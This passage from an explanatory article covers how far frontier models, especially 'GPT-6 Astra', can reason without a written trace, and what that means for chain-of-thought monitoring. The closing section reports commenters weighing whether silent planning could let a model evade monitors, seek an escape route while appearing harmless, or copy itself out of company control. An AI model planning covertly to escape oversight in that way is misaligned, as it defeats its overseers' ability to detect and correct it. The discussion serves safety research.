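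The analysts therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks with problems of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. This brought the estimate down to about 19 minutes, with a range of 8 minutes to 1 hour. When they left out the benchmarks that Astra had nearly mastered, the estimate was 9 minutes. Their best guess is 15 to 40 minutes. One commenter objected that nothing in the data justifies assuming complete failure at two hours, and that Astra might well solve about half of new problems lasting two to four hours. That objection seems right, and it makes the upper end of the range close to arbitrary, though the lower end is better supported.

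The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, used only mathematics problems. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) gives AISI's overall conclusion that several properties that make models possible to oversee are weakening. According to the Chinese news site Ifeng, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), the institute found that GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best model it had tested before reached about 6 minutes. In the other study, Astra's horizon on competition problems was about 24 minutes, with a range of 17 to 41, so the two measurements are roughly compatible.

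Filler improved even Astra's accuracy on the competition problems. Accuracy was 77.1% with no filler, and it rose by 2 points with ten filler numbers, 6.5 with fifty and 12.4 with five hundred. In about 71,000 of these tests, OpenAI's software reported no hidden reasoning tokens. The gains were smaller on other tests, and on a numerical test of strategic scheming, ten filler tokens lowered the model's score by 14 points.

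### Planning puzzles

A 20-minute mathematics problem doesn't necessarily require planning. A person may spend most of that time on arithmetic that a network does at once, or looking for a theorem that the network recalls immediately. Some of the other benchmarks come closer to planning in the sense of choosing a first move by its consequences:

| Task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Astra's 50% horizon |
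|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% | 24 minutes |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% | 1.2 minutes |
| Tower of London | 37% | 70% | 17 seconds |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% | 1.5 minutes |
| KenKen | 3% | 15% | 15 seconds |
| Following a chain of lookups | 63% | 100% | Too long to measure |

Astra followed chains of up to ten lookups without an error, while GPT-5.4 could look only about seven steps ahead on star graphs. The two tasks test different abilities, because only the star-graph task requires choosing between branches.

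The Tower of London is a psychologists' test of planning in which the solver rearranges coloured balls on pegs to match a pattern. The solver has to consider the order of moves, because one ball may have to move before another can reach its place. Astra solved 70% of these puzzles, but its horizon of 17 seconds means that they were mostly puzzles that people solve quickly. Chess puzzles also depend on the opponent's replies, yet Ruoss and colleagues' chess network solved nearly all of its puzzles without explicit search, so a good score may come from recognising a type of position.

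Sudoku and KenKen, a similar puzzle in which groups of cells must give a stated arithmetic result, are harder to solve by recognition. Every deduction changes what is possible elsewhere in the grid, and a wrong guess may go unnoticed until much later. GPT-6 Astra improved little on GPT-5.5 at Sudoku and solved only 15% of the KenKen puzzles. Written backtracking also helped Qin and colleagues' small models most on hard Sudoku.

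On these puzzles, a frontier model can plan without writing for problems that take a person between a few seconds and a minute or two. Its horizon in mathematics is much longer. Across the 16 benchmarks that each gave a usable figure, horizons ranged from 15 seconds to 2.6 hours, with a median of two or three minutes. A single number for "reasoning without writing" doesn't capture most of this variation, and the high mathematics figures shouldn't be read as measurements of planning.

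### The link to pretraining

As far as anyone outside the companies knows, none of these models were specially trained to answer without a trace, so the ability presumably comes from elsewhere. Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) looked for its source in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* and found that models reason better without writing when their base model, the version produced by pretraining, has lower perplexity. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, and its logarithm is the average next-token loss.

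The link has a plausible explanation, although the correlation alone can't establish it. In pretraining, the model must predict each token in a single pass, without writing notes first. Published solutions leave out much of the thinking behind them, as Xiang and colleagues complained. A model that did some of that thinking internally would predict the next printed step better, which pretraining rewards. But better prediction also comes from knowing more facts and recognising more standard problems, which would raise scores on immediate answers without any longer chain of reasoning.

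If the relationship holds, pretraining should have improved faster around the time these abilities jumped, and it did. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its models since GPT-3.5. Log-perplexity on a fixed sample of the company's own code fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February, roughly seven times as fast. The timing fits the jump in ability from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra. But the data cover one company's models on one kind of text, and the faster period is less than a year long.

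Architecture is another possible cause. Wang and colleagues report that some architectural changes also improve reasoning without writing. The LessWrong post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) cites press reports that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which runs some of its layers more than once in each pass. Looping adds serial depth, though perhaps not much, given the estimate from OpenAI's chief scientist that Sheffield and colleagues quote. OpenAI has published little about the design, so outsiders can't yet tell how much of Astra's improvement came from extra depth and how much from better use of existing depth.

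### Reading traces as a safety check

Developers rely partly on chain-of-thought monitoring to catch harmful intentions before a model acts. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and research institutes, calls this promising but possibly fragile. Whether a trace is necessary matters for monitoring because, as Xu and colleagues noted, a model has to write down any plan that it can't work out internally. Emmons and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Brauer and colleagues, argue that when a task requires a trace, models struggle to evade a monitor without a lot of help. On this view, the trace doesn't need to be complete or faithful, so long as it contains enough to reveal the misbehaviour. The argument doesn't cover the growing set of tasks that a model can do without writing. Commenters on the GPT-6 Astra estimates disagreed about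 how much that matters already. One thought that even four minutes' worth of silent planning was enough to consider how to look for an escape route while appearing harmless. Another thought that 15 to 60 minutes' worth was too little for a model to evade good monitors or copy itself out of a company's control. The puzzle results support the second view for plans with many dependent steps, but a short plan to hide something may need only a few. Overseers could also read the network's internal states, as Brauer and colleagues did with the dots, though so far this has revealed sums and place names rather than intentions.
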